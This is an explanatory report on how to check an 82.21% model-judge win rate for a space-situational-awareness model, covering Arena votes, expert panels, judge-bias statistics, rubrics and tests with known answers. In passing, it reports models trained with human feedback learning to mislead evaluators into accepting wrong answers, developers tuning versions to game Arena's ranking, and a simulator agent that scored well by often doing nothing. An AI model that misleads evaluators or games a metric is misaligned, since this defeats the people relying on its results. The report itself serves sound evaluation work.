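As a modest check, specialists could mark the answers that the judge, Qwen3-Max, gives to 200 of the questions. The team could then calculate SSA-LLM-8B's win rate separately for the questions the judge got right and those it got wrong. If the judge got 140 right, the win rate's margin of error would be about 6 points on those questions and 10 on the other 60. A win rate near 82% on the questions the judge got right would be much better evidence of technical quality than the same rate on those it got wrong.

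## What human voters reward, and how experts differ

Linghu and colleagues could replace Qwen3-Max with human judges. People have no model family to favour, and they know what they need from an answer. But they can prefer the more polished of two answers without noticing that it is wrong, and most have less knowledge of orbital mechanics than Qwen3-Max. How well their votes measure quality depends on who votes, what they ask and how carefully they check the answers.

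### The case for public votes

Arena gets new questions from its visitors instead of from a developer. In the mid-2026 post *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million visitors a month. With that many votes, one careless visitor has little effect on the results.

Many careless visitors would affect the win rates, so Chiang and colleagues tried to detect them by comparing each person's votes with the usual votes on the same models. They tested the method on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times. At its stricter setting, the method flagged 13 of the second group and wrongly flagged one ordinary visitor.

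To check the votes, they also had graduate students at Berkeley judge a random sample of 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models again, as experts. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and had to check the facts with a search engine or similar sources. Each comparison took them three to five minutes. GPT-4 also judged the same answers. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's win rates.

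| Judge | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| One expert | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Another expert | 86.9% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 79.4% |

Visitors picked the same answer as an expert 73% to 83% of the time. The two experts agreed on 79% of comparisons in one match-up and 90% in the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of this gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

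Visitors and experts both preferred GPT-4 Turbo, but the visitors did so by a smaller margin. The visitors' win rates would be the same if they had voted like the experts but chosen at random in 18% of the comparisons with Llama 2 and 27% of those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Random mistakes of this kind pull a win rate towards 50% without changing which model is ahead.

The result is reassuring about the Arena of early 2024, but the test was easy. GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than its opponents, and the experts were good fact-checkers rather than specialists in each question's subject. Visitors would find it harder to judge between two strong models that make subtler mistakes.

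### What voters reward besides correctness

Voters' mistakes distort win rates more when they all favour the same kind of answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had models write more and less assertive answers and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive answers.

Training a model to please people can make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of. They then gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to check each answer. The models had not improved at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

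Gudibande and colleagues' crowd workers were similarly impressed by fine-tuned models that had no more knowledge than the base models they were built from. Maia Polo and colleagues found that Arena's voters rewarded length more than model judges did, so replacing Qwen3-Max with human voters might increase the advantage of a model that writes long answers.

Public questions are also a poor sample of specialist work. When Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, the largest topic contained only 1% of the prompts. This variety is good for a general ranking, but it leaves few votes on any one field. Win rates also vary by topic. In a small test with a model judge and 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 beat Llama 2 70B 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% of the time on film recommendations.

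Suppose a domain model wins 70% of comparisons about satellites and 50% of all others. If 0.5% of comparisons are about satellites, its overall win rate is 50.1%.

### Private testing and uneven sampling

The most detailed criticism of Arena came from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena.

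Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing. Arena let developers test several unreleased versions of a model under false names and release whichever scored best. They counted 27 versions from Meta on the main site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores produces a score that is too high on average, even if the versions are equally good. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of σ, the expected excess of the best over the average grows with the number of versions:

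| Versions tested | Expected excess | If σ = 5 points | If σ = 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 | 17 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 8 | 46 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 10 | 60 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 11 | 67 |

The two sides disagreed mainly about σ. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated benefit of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Those figures would require a σ of roughly 65 and 27, respectively. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, where it called the spread in the simulation arbitrary and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The table gives the same gain for a σ of five points, which is close to the random error in a score based on 3,000 votes. In that case, new votes after the release would remove the excess.

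The reply is convincing if the versions' scores differ only by chance. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is unremarkable, as LMArena pointed out. But two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models in between. A gap of that size is less likely to be due to chance. If it is real, new votes won't remove it, because the developer will have found the version that Arena's voters prefer.

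LMArena considers this a benefit, because a good test should help people find the best model. Whether the test does so depends on why voters preferred that version. The developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first public reply did not address companies choosing their best score and hiding the rest, which gives them a reason to game the ranking.

Singh and colleagues also found that some models appeared far more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for a model from the small developer Reka was 3.3%. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Developers whose models appear more often receive more data, and Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total.

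Part of the argument over these shares was about definitions. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. But that 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding Singh and colleagues' 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. They then measured each copy's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard-Auto's questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

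| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, fell slightly. LMArena replied that a model judge on 500 fixed questions doesn't represent Arena's human votes. That is a fair defence of Arena but not of the automatic method, because training on similar prompts raised the win rate against a baseline without any sign of broader knowledge.

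LMArena promised several changes, including stating explicitly that any developer could test multiple versions of a model. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, the released model's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for voters ranked second on Arena, but dropped to fifth with style control. The standard version, which people could download, ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

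Arena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. In them, its answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model for human preference. Meta denied having trained on test questions.

The Decoder cautions that neighbouring models often have very similar scores, so a fall of 30 places sounds worse than it is. Still, style control accounted for only three of those places. The versions may also have differed in quality, but voters probably liked things that style control doesn't adjust for, such as a friendly tone.

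### Arena in late 2026

Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that income from this service reached a rate of $100 million a year in June 2026. Customers pay for what they use, so this income isn't guaranteed to recur. They can also get samples of the voters' feedback to verify the results (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Arena therefore earns money from companies it ranks, and some of what it sells them resembles the data in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

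The ranking itself has become very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the scores for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points and Gemini 4 Neon third with 1512. A lead of 15 points means

P(first beats third) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−15/400)) = 52.2%.

Out of 100 votes between them, the leader would get about 52, with ties split equally. The margins of error are 10 and 8 points, so the two intervals overlap. The model in 30th place, Claude Opus 4.8, was only 45 points behind the leader and would get about 44 of 100 votes against it. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was in seventh place, 21 points above Opus 4.8.

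We can infer little about a specialised field from these small differences. Gemini 4 Carbon's score came from 4,255 votes. If half a percent of them were about satellites, there would be only 21 votes on that subject, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

Arena has responded by dividing up its rankings. In November 2025 it launched Arena Expert, which includes only the hardest prompts from expert users (LMArena, *Studying the Frontier*). It also ranks models on prompts related to particular occupations. These categories make the questions more like professional work, but they don't ensure that the voter is qualified to judge the answers.

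Arena also uses measures other than votes. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, it randomly varies the parts of the system, including the model, and estimates how much each one improves the results. The measures include task success, users' comments, recovery from errors and attempts to use tools that don't exist. In the November rankings, Claude Fable 5.2 led the agent list with a net improvement of 27.44%, compared with 19.12% for the next model, but was eighth in the general text ranking.

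Arena offered human voting as an alternative to model judging. Since summer 2026, it has also used model judging to publish automatic scores for new models until enough people have voted.

### Votes by specialists

Restricting the vote to qualified people is a more direct way to get informed judgements. Stanford HAI's *MedArena* describes a site open only to clinicians. They sign in through Doximity, a professional network, or with their US healthcare provider number. They vote on answers to their own medical questions, much as visitors do on Arena, but they can recognise an implausible dose or an impractical test more easily than most people.

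On SciArena, researchers vote on answers about scientific literature. The site retrieves relevant papers and gives both models the same ones, so a model can't win because it had a better search tool. This also means that the votes don't measure how well a model finds papers by itself. The site converts both models' cited answers to plain text with one citation style before the vote, so headings and bold text can't influence the choice. In the first few months, 102 researchers cast more than 13,000 votes.

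Programming has the advantage that voters can try the product. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes a web-development comparison in which two anonymous models each build the website a visitor asked for, and the visitor sees the result even when it contains errors. A model will lose votes for a button that doesn't work, but probably not for a security hole, because voters can't see it on the screen.

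Specialists also ask harder questions. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, rated 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts about their own field as highly difficult, and 50.7% of legal professionals'. The difference in difficulty between professionals' prompts and other users' was smaller for technology than for medicine and law. The public's questions may therefore be a reasonable substitute for programmers' questions, but a worse one for doctors' or lawyers'.

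An arena for people who track satellites would have few possible voters, and much of their work is restricted. Paying a few specialists to judge a fixed set of answers makes more sense for a field this small.

### What disagreement between experts means

Specialists often disagree, and the reason affects how a developer should treat their votes. Suppose two answers advise an operator about a piece of debris with a 1-in-50,000 chance of hitting a satellite. One recommends moving the satellite and the other recommends waiting. Experts might disagree because:

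- One of them misread a figure or was tired. This is noise, and the same person might vote differently tomorrow.
- They were trained in different practices. One organisation might move a satellite when the risk exceeds 1 in 100,000, and another only above 1 in 10,000.
- They want the answer for different purposes. Someone on shift needs an instruction, while someone reviewing the decision needs the reasoning behind it.

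More votes reduce noise, but they can't resolve the other causes of disagreement between experts. The same agreement rate can result from noise or from firm differences of opinion. For example, the 75% agreement between Szymanski and colleagues' dietetics experts could result from noise if each expert independently picked the better answer 85% of the time. It could also result if all of them agreed on half the questions and were evenly and firmly divided on the rest.

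| | Disagreement is all noise | Half the questions divide the field |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 75% | 75% |
| An expert repeats their own earlier choice | 75% | 100% |
| Highest agreement any judge can reach with one expert | 85% | 75% |
| Highest agreement with the majority of three experts | 94% | 75% |

The limits in the last two rows apply to any judge, human or model. If the disagreement is noise, a judge that matches a single expert 75% of the time has room to improve, and comparing it with a panel would show this more clearly. If the field is divided, the same judge is already perfect by this measure, and training it to agree more often with one set of experts would only teach it to favour their views.

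Asking experts to judge some pairs again after a few weeks helps to show whether they disagree because their judgments are inconsistent or because their preferences differ. SciArena reported that researchers were highly consistent with themselves and had high agreement with each other. Most disagreements among Chiang and colleagues' experts were over prompts with no single correct answer, where a person could argue for either response.

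A single win rate can mislead when groups of experts in a field prefer different models. If every operator on shift prefers the domain model's answers and every reviewer prefers the baseline's, equal numbers of each give a win rate of 50%, which makes the models look interchangeable. A buyer could use separate win rates for the two groups to decide which model to choose.

### What expert votes cost

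Arena's voters are unpaid, while developers pay doctors, lawyers and people with doctorates $60 to $200 an hour to grade answers, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Chiang and colleagues' experts took four minutes per comparison. At that pace, one specialist would need about 110 hours to judge all 1,644 pairs from the SSA-LLM-8B test, which would cost $6,600 to $22,000. Three specialists per pair would cost up to $66,000, and checking a long derivation could easily take 20 minutes instead of four.

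A model judge is hundreds of times cheaper. IT之家 lists Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. If each verdict took 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, judging every pair in both orders would cost about $30.

A model judge is cheaper than experts and can cover far more questions, but this reduces only random error, not bias. With 100 independent expert comparisons of evenly matched models, the win rate has a standard error of five percentage points. A model judge whose bias shifts the win rate by five points is typically just as far off, even with an unlimited number of questions. If its bias is only two points, a developer would need 625 expert comparisons to match it, which would take more than 200 hours at 20 minutes each.

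## Checking a win rate against experts, rubrics and known answers

A developer who can't afford expert verdicts on every question can pay for a few and use them to check the judge. Even with no expert verdicts, the developer can use simple arithmetic to narrow down what an 82% win rate could mean.

### How high a win rate an imperfect judge can produce

Leave out ties, and let w be the share of questions on which experts prefer the domain model's answer. Suppose the judge agrees with the experts with probability a, whichever model wrote the better answer. The judge picks the domain model either by agreeing with experts who prefer it or by disagreeing with experts who prefer the baseline, so

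win rate = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

= a − (1 − w) × (2a − 1).

If the judge does at least as well as chance, the amount subtracted in the second line can't be negative, so the win rate can't exceed a. An 82% win rate therefore requires a judge that agrees with experts at least 82% of the time, or one whose errors favour the domain model.

Errors that favour neither model pull the win rate towards 50%, so the experts' own preference would have to be stronger than the judge's:

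| Judge's agreement with experts | Expert win rate implied by a judged 82.21% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 90.3% |
| 85% | 96.0% |
| Below 82.21% | Impossible without a bias towards the domain model |

On SciArena, o3 agreed with researchers only 65% of the time. If Qwen3-Max agreed with experts no more often on SSA-Test, its errors must have favoured SSA-LLM-8B. It may well have agreed more often if many of the pairs were easy, but Linghu and colleagues had no expert verdicts to compare with its own.

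Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general formula that allows for bias. Let t be the probability that the judge picks the domain model when experts prefer it, and f the probability that the judge picks it when experts prefer the baseline. Then

expert win rate = (judged win rate − f) ÷ (t − f).

If t is 0.95 and f is 0.65, a judged win rate of 82.21% means that experts prefer the domain model on only 57% of questions. A developer can also use the formula to decide what judged win rate to require. With these error rates, it would have to exceed 80% to imply that experts prefer the domain model on more than half of questions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops this use of the formula for pass-or-fail tests.

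A developer who knows only the judge's overall rate of agreement with experts, r, can still bound the error in the win rate. The judge's and experts' win rates can differ only because of questions on which they disagree, so the gap is at most 1 − r. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that the gap can be that large in either direction. For SSA-LLM-8B, agreement above 68% on these pairs would guarantee that experts also preferred it on most questions.

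Ranking several models requires much higher agreement between the judge and experts. If they agree 90% of the time for each model, one win rate could be ten points too high and another ten points too low, so the ranking is certain to be correct only for models whose true win rates are more than 20 points apart.

### Correcting the judge with a few expert verdicts

Prediction-powered estimation combines many cheap verdicts with a few reliable ones. The judge compares the answers to every question, experts compare a random subset, and the corrected win rate is

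judge's average on all questions + average of (expert − judge) on the subset.

Each verdict is 1 if the domain model wins and 0 if it loses. The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second term estimates that bias and removes it.

Suppose the judge gives the domain model 82% on 1,644 questions. Experts compare 150 of them and give it 70%, while the judge gives it 82% on the same 150. The corrected win rate is 82% + (70% − 82%) = 70%, which is also what the expert verdicts say by themselves. The judge can only help by narrowing the margin of error, which is approximately

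1.96 × √(variance of the judge's verdicts ÷ 1,644 + variance of the differences ÷ 150).

The first variance is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148. The second depends on how often the judge and the experts differ. If they differ on 32% of the questions, the second variance is 0.32 − 0.12² = 0.306 and the margin is about 9 points, which is wider than the 7.3 points the developer would get from the 150 expert verdicts alone. If they differ on only 12%, and the judge favours the domain model in every disagreement, the second variance is 0.106 and the margin is about 5.5 points.

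The correction can therefore add more noise than it removes. A tuned version avoids this by giving the judge less weight when its verdicts are poor predictors of the experts' verdicts. With the best weight, this version is never worse than using the expert verdicts alone. In the first case the margin returns to about 7.3 points, so the 1,644 model verdicts add almost nothing, while in the second case the margin is about 5.4 points.

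The largest possible saving depends on the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. Even with unlimited model verdicts, each expert verdict is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

expert verdicts without a judge. The correlation is 0.15 in the first case and 0.72 in the second, so the 150 expert verdicts are worth at most 153 or 307.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* puts the limit on such savings at a factor of two. In a pairwise test, this limit applies when the judge's agreement with experts is no higher than the model's true win rate. It applies in the first example, where agreement is 68% and the true win rate is 70%, but not in the second, where agreement is 88%. If experts really did prefer SSA-LLM-8B on 82% of questions, Qwen3-Max would have to agree with them more than 82% of the time for the limit not to apply.

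High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving either. Suppose experts prefer the domain model on 90% of questions, and a judge picks it on a random 90% of questions. The judge agrees with the experts 82% of the time and gets the overall win rate exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are better.

Lee and colleagues tested a related correction, based on the formula with t and f, on human votes from Arena comparing Alpaca 13B with other models. None of the seven judges they tested gave a more precise estimate than the human votes alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate in both directions must be right at least 85% of the time to help at all, and about 90% of the time if the true win rate is 82%. Judging was easier on AlpacaEval, where the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

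Another correction is Maia Polo and colleagues' statistical model, which uses a small set of human verdicts to recalibrate the judge's probabilities and can adjust for features such as length at the same time. But it requires the judge's probability for each verdict, or repeated verdicts from which to estimate that probability.

### Why the expert verdicts must come from the same comparison

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that measuring a judge's error rates once and applying them to every later model can go badly wrong. A developer might want to do this because expert time is expensive. In the study, two judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro questions, and Fiedler compared their marks with the known answers.

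In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than the other model, but Mistral Large's raw marks as judge put it 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Applying the same error rates to both models widened the apparent gap to 33 points, because the judge was much worse at spotting Gemma's wrong answers than those shared rates implied.

Prediction-powered estimation with separate labels for each model ranked the two models correctly but still overstated the lead, at about 14 or 15 points. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the raw marks again showed a significant difference that didn't exist.

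These judges marked single answers, but a pairwise test can fail in the same way. A judge's error rates for two ordinary versions of Qwen may be a poor guide to its errors on SSA-LLM-8B, which learned its style from another Qwen model. The safest subset is a random sample of the pairs that produced the win rate. Prediction-powered estimation depends on random sampling, because a subset with an unusual share of difficult pairs would give the wrong correction.

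*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations make no such correction and either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as combining several prompts. Fiedler recommends that a report state whether its results are raw or corrected, how many human labels it used and which models they covered. It should also give the judge's error rates in each direction and the sources of randomness the interval includes. If the judge proves unreliable, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable number.

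By these standards, SSA-LLM-8B's 82.21% is a raw result with no expert labels, no error rates and an interval of unknown origin.

### Rubrics

Expert comparisons are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, acknowledges that a different panel would produce different numbers and that the original experts may not be available when a new model appears. A rubric preserves some of the experts' judgement. They write down what a good answer must contain, and a model judge checks each new answer against the list.

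Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe one of the largest collections. At Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote 600 finance and 500 law tasks, based on their own work or questions from clients. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with whole-number weights from −10 for a critical error to +10 for something essential. Each criterion has to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information needed to check it. The score for an answer is

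sum of the weights of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive weights.

The experts have already decided what matters and how much, so the judge only has to recognise whether each point is there. This is closer to checking an answer against a reference.

Model judges do this about as consistently as people. Two experts and several model judges marked answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 of the tasks. The table gives the average agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

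| Who agreed with the experts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

This is good evidence that a cheap judge can apply a rubric. But a kappa of 0.6 is far from perfect agreement, even though the criteria were meant to be objective.

A rubric also measures absolute quality, whereas a win rate only compares models. In the 2025 results, none of the 20 models scored above 51% in finance or 50% in law. Results by category show where a model is weak. On questions about international tax law, for example, GPT-5 met 64% of the requirements and Grok 4 met only 16%.

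The score can still hide a dangerous mistake. Here is a hypothetical rubric for the operator's question about debris, applied to two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct collision probability | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a direction and duration for the burn | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the time of closest approach | +7 | Yes | No |
| States the tracking error | +5 | Yes | No |
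| Recommends a burn towards the debris | −10 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% |

The detailed answer would cause a collision and still scores higher, because no single criterion can deduct more than ten points. A developer can avoid this by counting critical errors separately, or by giving a score of zero to any answer that contains one.

Longer answers have an advantage under rubrics too, since they have more chances to meet a criterion. In PRBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking had similar scores in finance, although Kimi's answers were much shorter.

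Medicine has the best-known rubrics. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses. A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports that HealthBench Professional scores are adjusted for length. *ClinConsensus* covers Chinese clinical practice, which HealthBench's guidelines do not. It uses two judges, GPT-5.1 and a physician-supervised version of Qwen3-8B.

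A rubric also reflects the views of the people who wrote it. When independent experts reviewed PRBench's criteria, they accepted 93.9%, which leaves about one disputed criterion per task. They were reviewing a finished list, so they may have accepted criteria they would not have thought to include. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. A rubric from one space agency might penalise a manoeuvre that another agency's rules require.

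### Questions with known answers

Some technical questions need neither a rubric nor a judge. The satellite at 500 km takes 94.6 minutes to complete an orbit, and a program could accept any answer between 94 and 95 minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues against using a model judge for properties that a program can observe exactly, because the judge adds cost and errors but no information.

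Parameter calculation is one of the nine question types in SSA-Test, so a program could mark some of the existing questions this way. A model wrote the reference answers, so specialists would first have to confirm them. The results would show whether SSA-LLM-8B calculates more accurately than its parent model, regardless of how well either presents its answers.

Checking against known answers covers only part of the work. A choice between two sensors may have no single right answer, and a model can reach the right number by an invalid method. Published questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. Changing the altitude or the satellite's mass makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorised answer, but ten versions of one calculation shouldn't count as ten independent questions.

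Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but have their own problems. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) found that shuffling the options on MMLU changed the ranking of models. They also cite evidence that models can answer many questions in popular tests from the options alone.

Their alternative builds a test from a field's texts without a language model. A program finds the field's keywords and selects related sentences. It then cuts each sentence off just before a technical term. For example, one sentence about reinforcement learning ends at "the use of an Experience", and the next word should be "Replay". The score depends on how high the model being tested ranks the correct word among all possible next words.

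Results on this test correlated at 0.99 with results on a similar test that experts had compiled by hand from a textbook. The method is cheap, and a team can make a new test from documents published after the model's training. Sharma and colleagues also found that training models to follow instructions usually lowered their scores, so the test can detect a loss of knowledge that a more polished answer would hide.

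But predicting a term is easier than using it correctly. A model could complete a sentence about atmospheric drag and still give the wrong sign when calculating its effect. The test also requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Linghu and colleagues have this access because they trained SSA-LLM-8B themselves from a model with downloadable weights.

*AstroMind* provides another test in the same field and already includes results for Qwen3-8B. Running SSA-LLM-8B on the same questions would show whether fine-tuning helped on a test that neither its developers nor their pipeline wrote.

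### Running the answer

If the answer is a program, a developer can test it by running it. SSA-Test includes questions about implementing algorithms, but Qwen3-Max only compared the text of the answers. A program that predicts a satellite's position could read well but fail when run.

Linghu and colleagues reported one test of this kind, LiveCodeBench, which runs a model's code on general programming problems. Without visible reasoning, SSA-LLM-8B scored 19.78% and its parent scored 23.08%. With visible reasoning, the scores were 40.11% and 46.70%. These percentages fit a test of 182 problems, which would make the differences six and twelve problems. The larger difference is statistically significant only if there were no more than about 37 problems that only one of the models solved. Linghu and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety in the training data's code. The model's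 code for space problems might have improved, but nobody has tested that by running it.

A developer can build a simulated workplace to test work that involves several actions. *PhysicianBench* (2026) has 100 tasks in an electronic health-records system, drawn from 21 medical subspecialties and reviewed by 11 physicians. A program can check whether an order or a result is in the patient's record, but it can't easily judge the reasoning in a clinical note. One test in *InclusionMed* therefore combines checks on the record with rubrics for reasoning and documentation.

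Simple checks can compare well with model judges. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several methods on 120 task attempts by AI agents, labelled by two human annotators. Even the strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not significantly better than a rule-based check, though the sample was too small to establish that the two were equally good. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy that the agents were supposed to follow made it too strict.

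A model can pass these tests without doing the job well, which is their main weakness. If the test cases for an orbit program include only circular orbits, a program that fails on elliptical ones will pass. *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (2025) describes a model that appeared efficient in a spaceflight simulator because it often made no move. A score for fuel use means little unless the spacecraft also reaches its target. Simulators also simplify the physics, so success in one doesn't guarantee success with a real satellite.

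### A small evaluation for SSA-LLM-8B

A modest evaluation could combine these methods, since they have different weaknesses. SSA-LLM-8B and Qwen3-8B would answer every question with the same settings and the same instructions about what a good answer should contain. The team would publish the pass marks before seeing any results.

| Part | Size | Who or what decides | Approximate margin of error |
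|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations with known answers | 300 | A program | 6 points on the difference in accuracy |
| Code and simulated tasks | 50 | Hidden test cases | 15 points on the difference in success rate |
| Blind comparisons on SSA-Test | 200, chosen at random | Two specialists for each pair | At most 7 points on the win rate |
| Questions from satellite operators | 60 | Rubrics, with critical errors counted separately | 6 points on the difference in score |

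The first two margins assume that on 30% of the questions, one model succeeds and the other fails. The last assumes that the difference between the models' rubric scores has a standard deviation of 25 points. In the blind comparisons, a split between the two specialists would count as a tie.

Specialists might need 20 minutes for each comparison, 10 minutes for each calculation, and an hour to write each rubric or coding task. That comes to about 290 hours, or $18,000 to $59,000 at $60 to $200 an hour. The calculations and code should come first, because if SSA-LLM-8B did badly on them, the team could skip the comparisons, which take almost half the time.

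Qwen3-Max would judge all 1,644 pairs, including the 200 that the specialists compared. The tuned correction would combine the two sets of verdicts. The 200 shared pairs would show, for each model, how often the judge agreed with specialists who preferred it. If it agreed often enough, the margin would shrink to about five points. If not, the team would lose nothing by relying on the specialists alone.

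The 60 operator questions are too few to show that the model is safe. When a test finds no critical errors in n answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which is 5% here. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 answers without a critical error.

Two results would overturn the claim that the 82.21% win rate shows SSA-LLM-8B to be better than its parent at space situational awareness:

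- The specialists give it a win rate of 56% or less. The interval would then include 50%, so the test would not have shown that specialists prefer it at all. If their true win rate were 60%, the model would pass this test about four times in five, and if it were 70%, almost always.
- Its accuracy on the calculations is more than six points below its parent's. Specialists might still prefer its answers for their layout or completeness, but the model would have become worse at a central part of the work.
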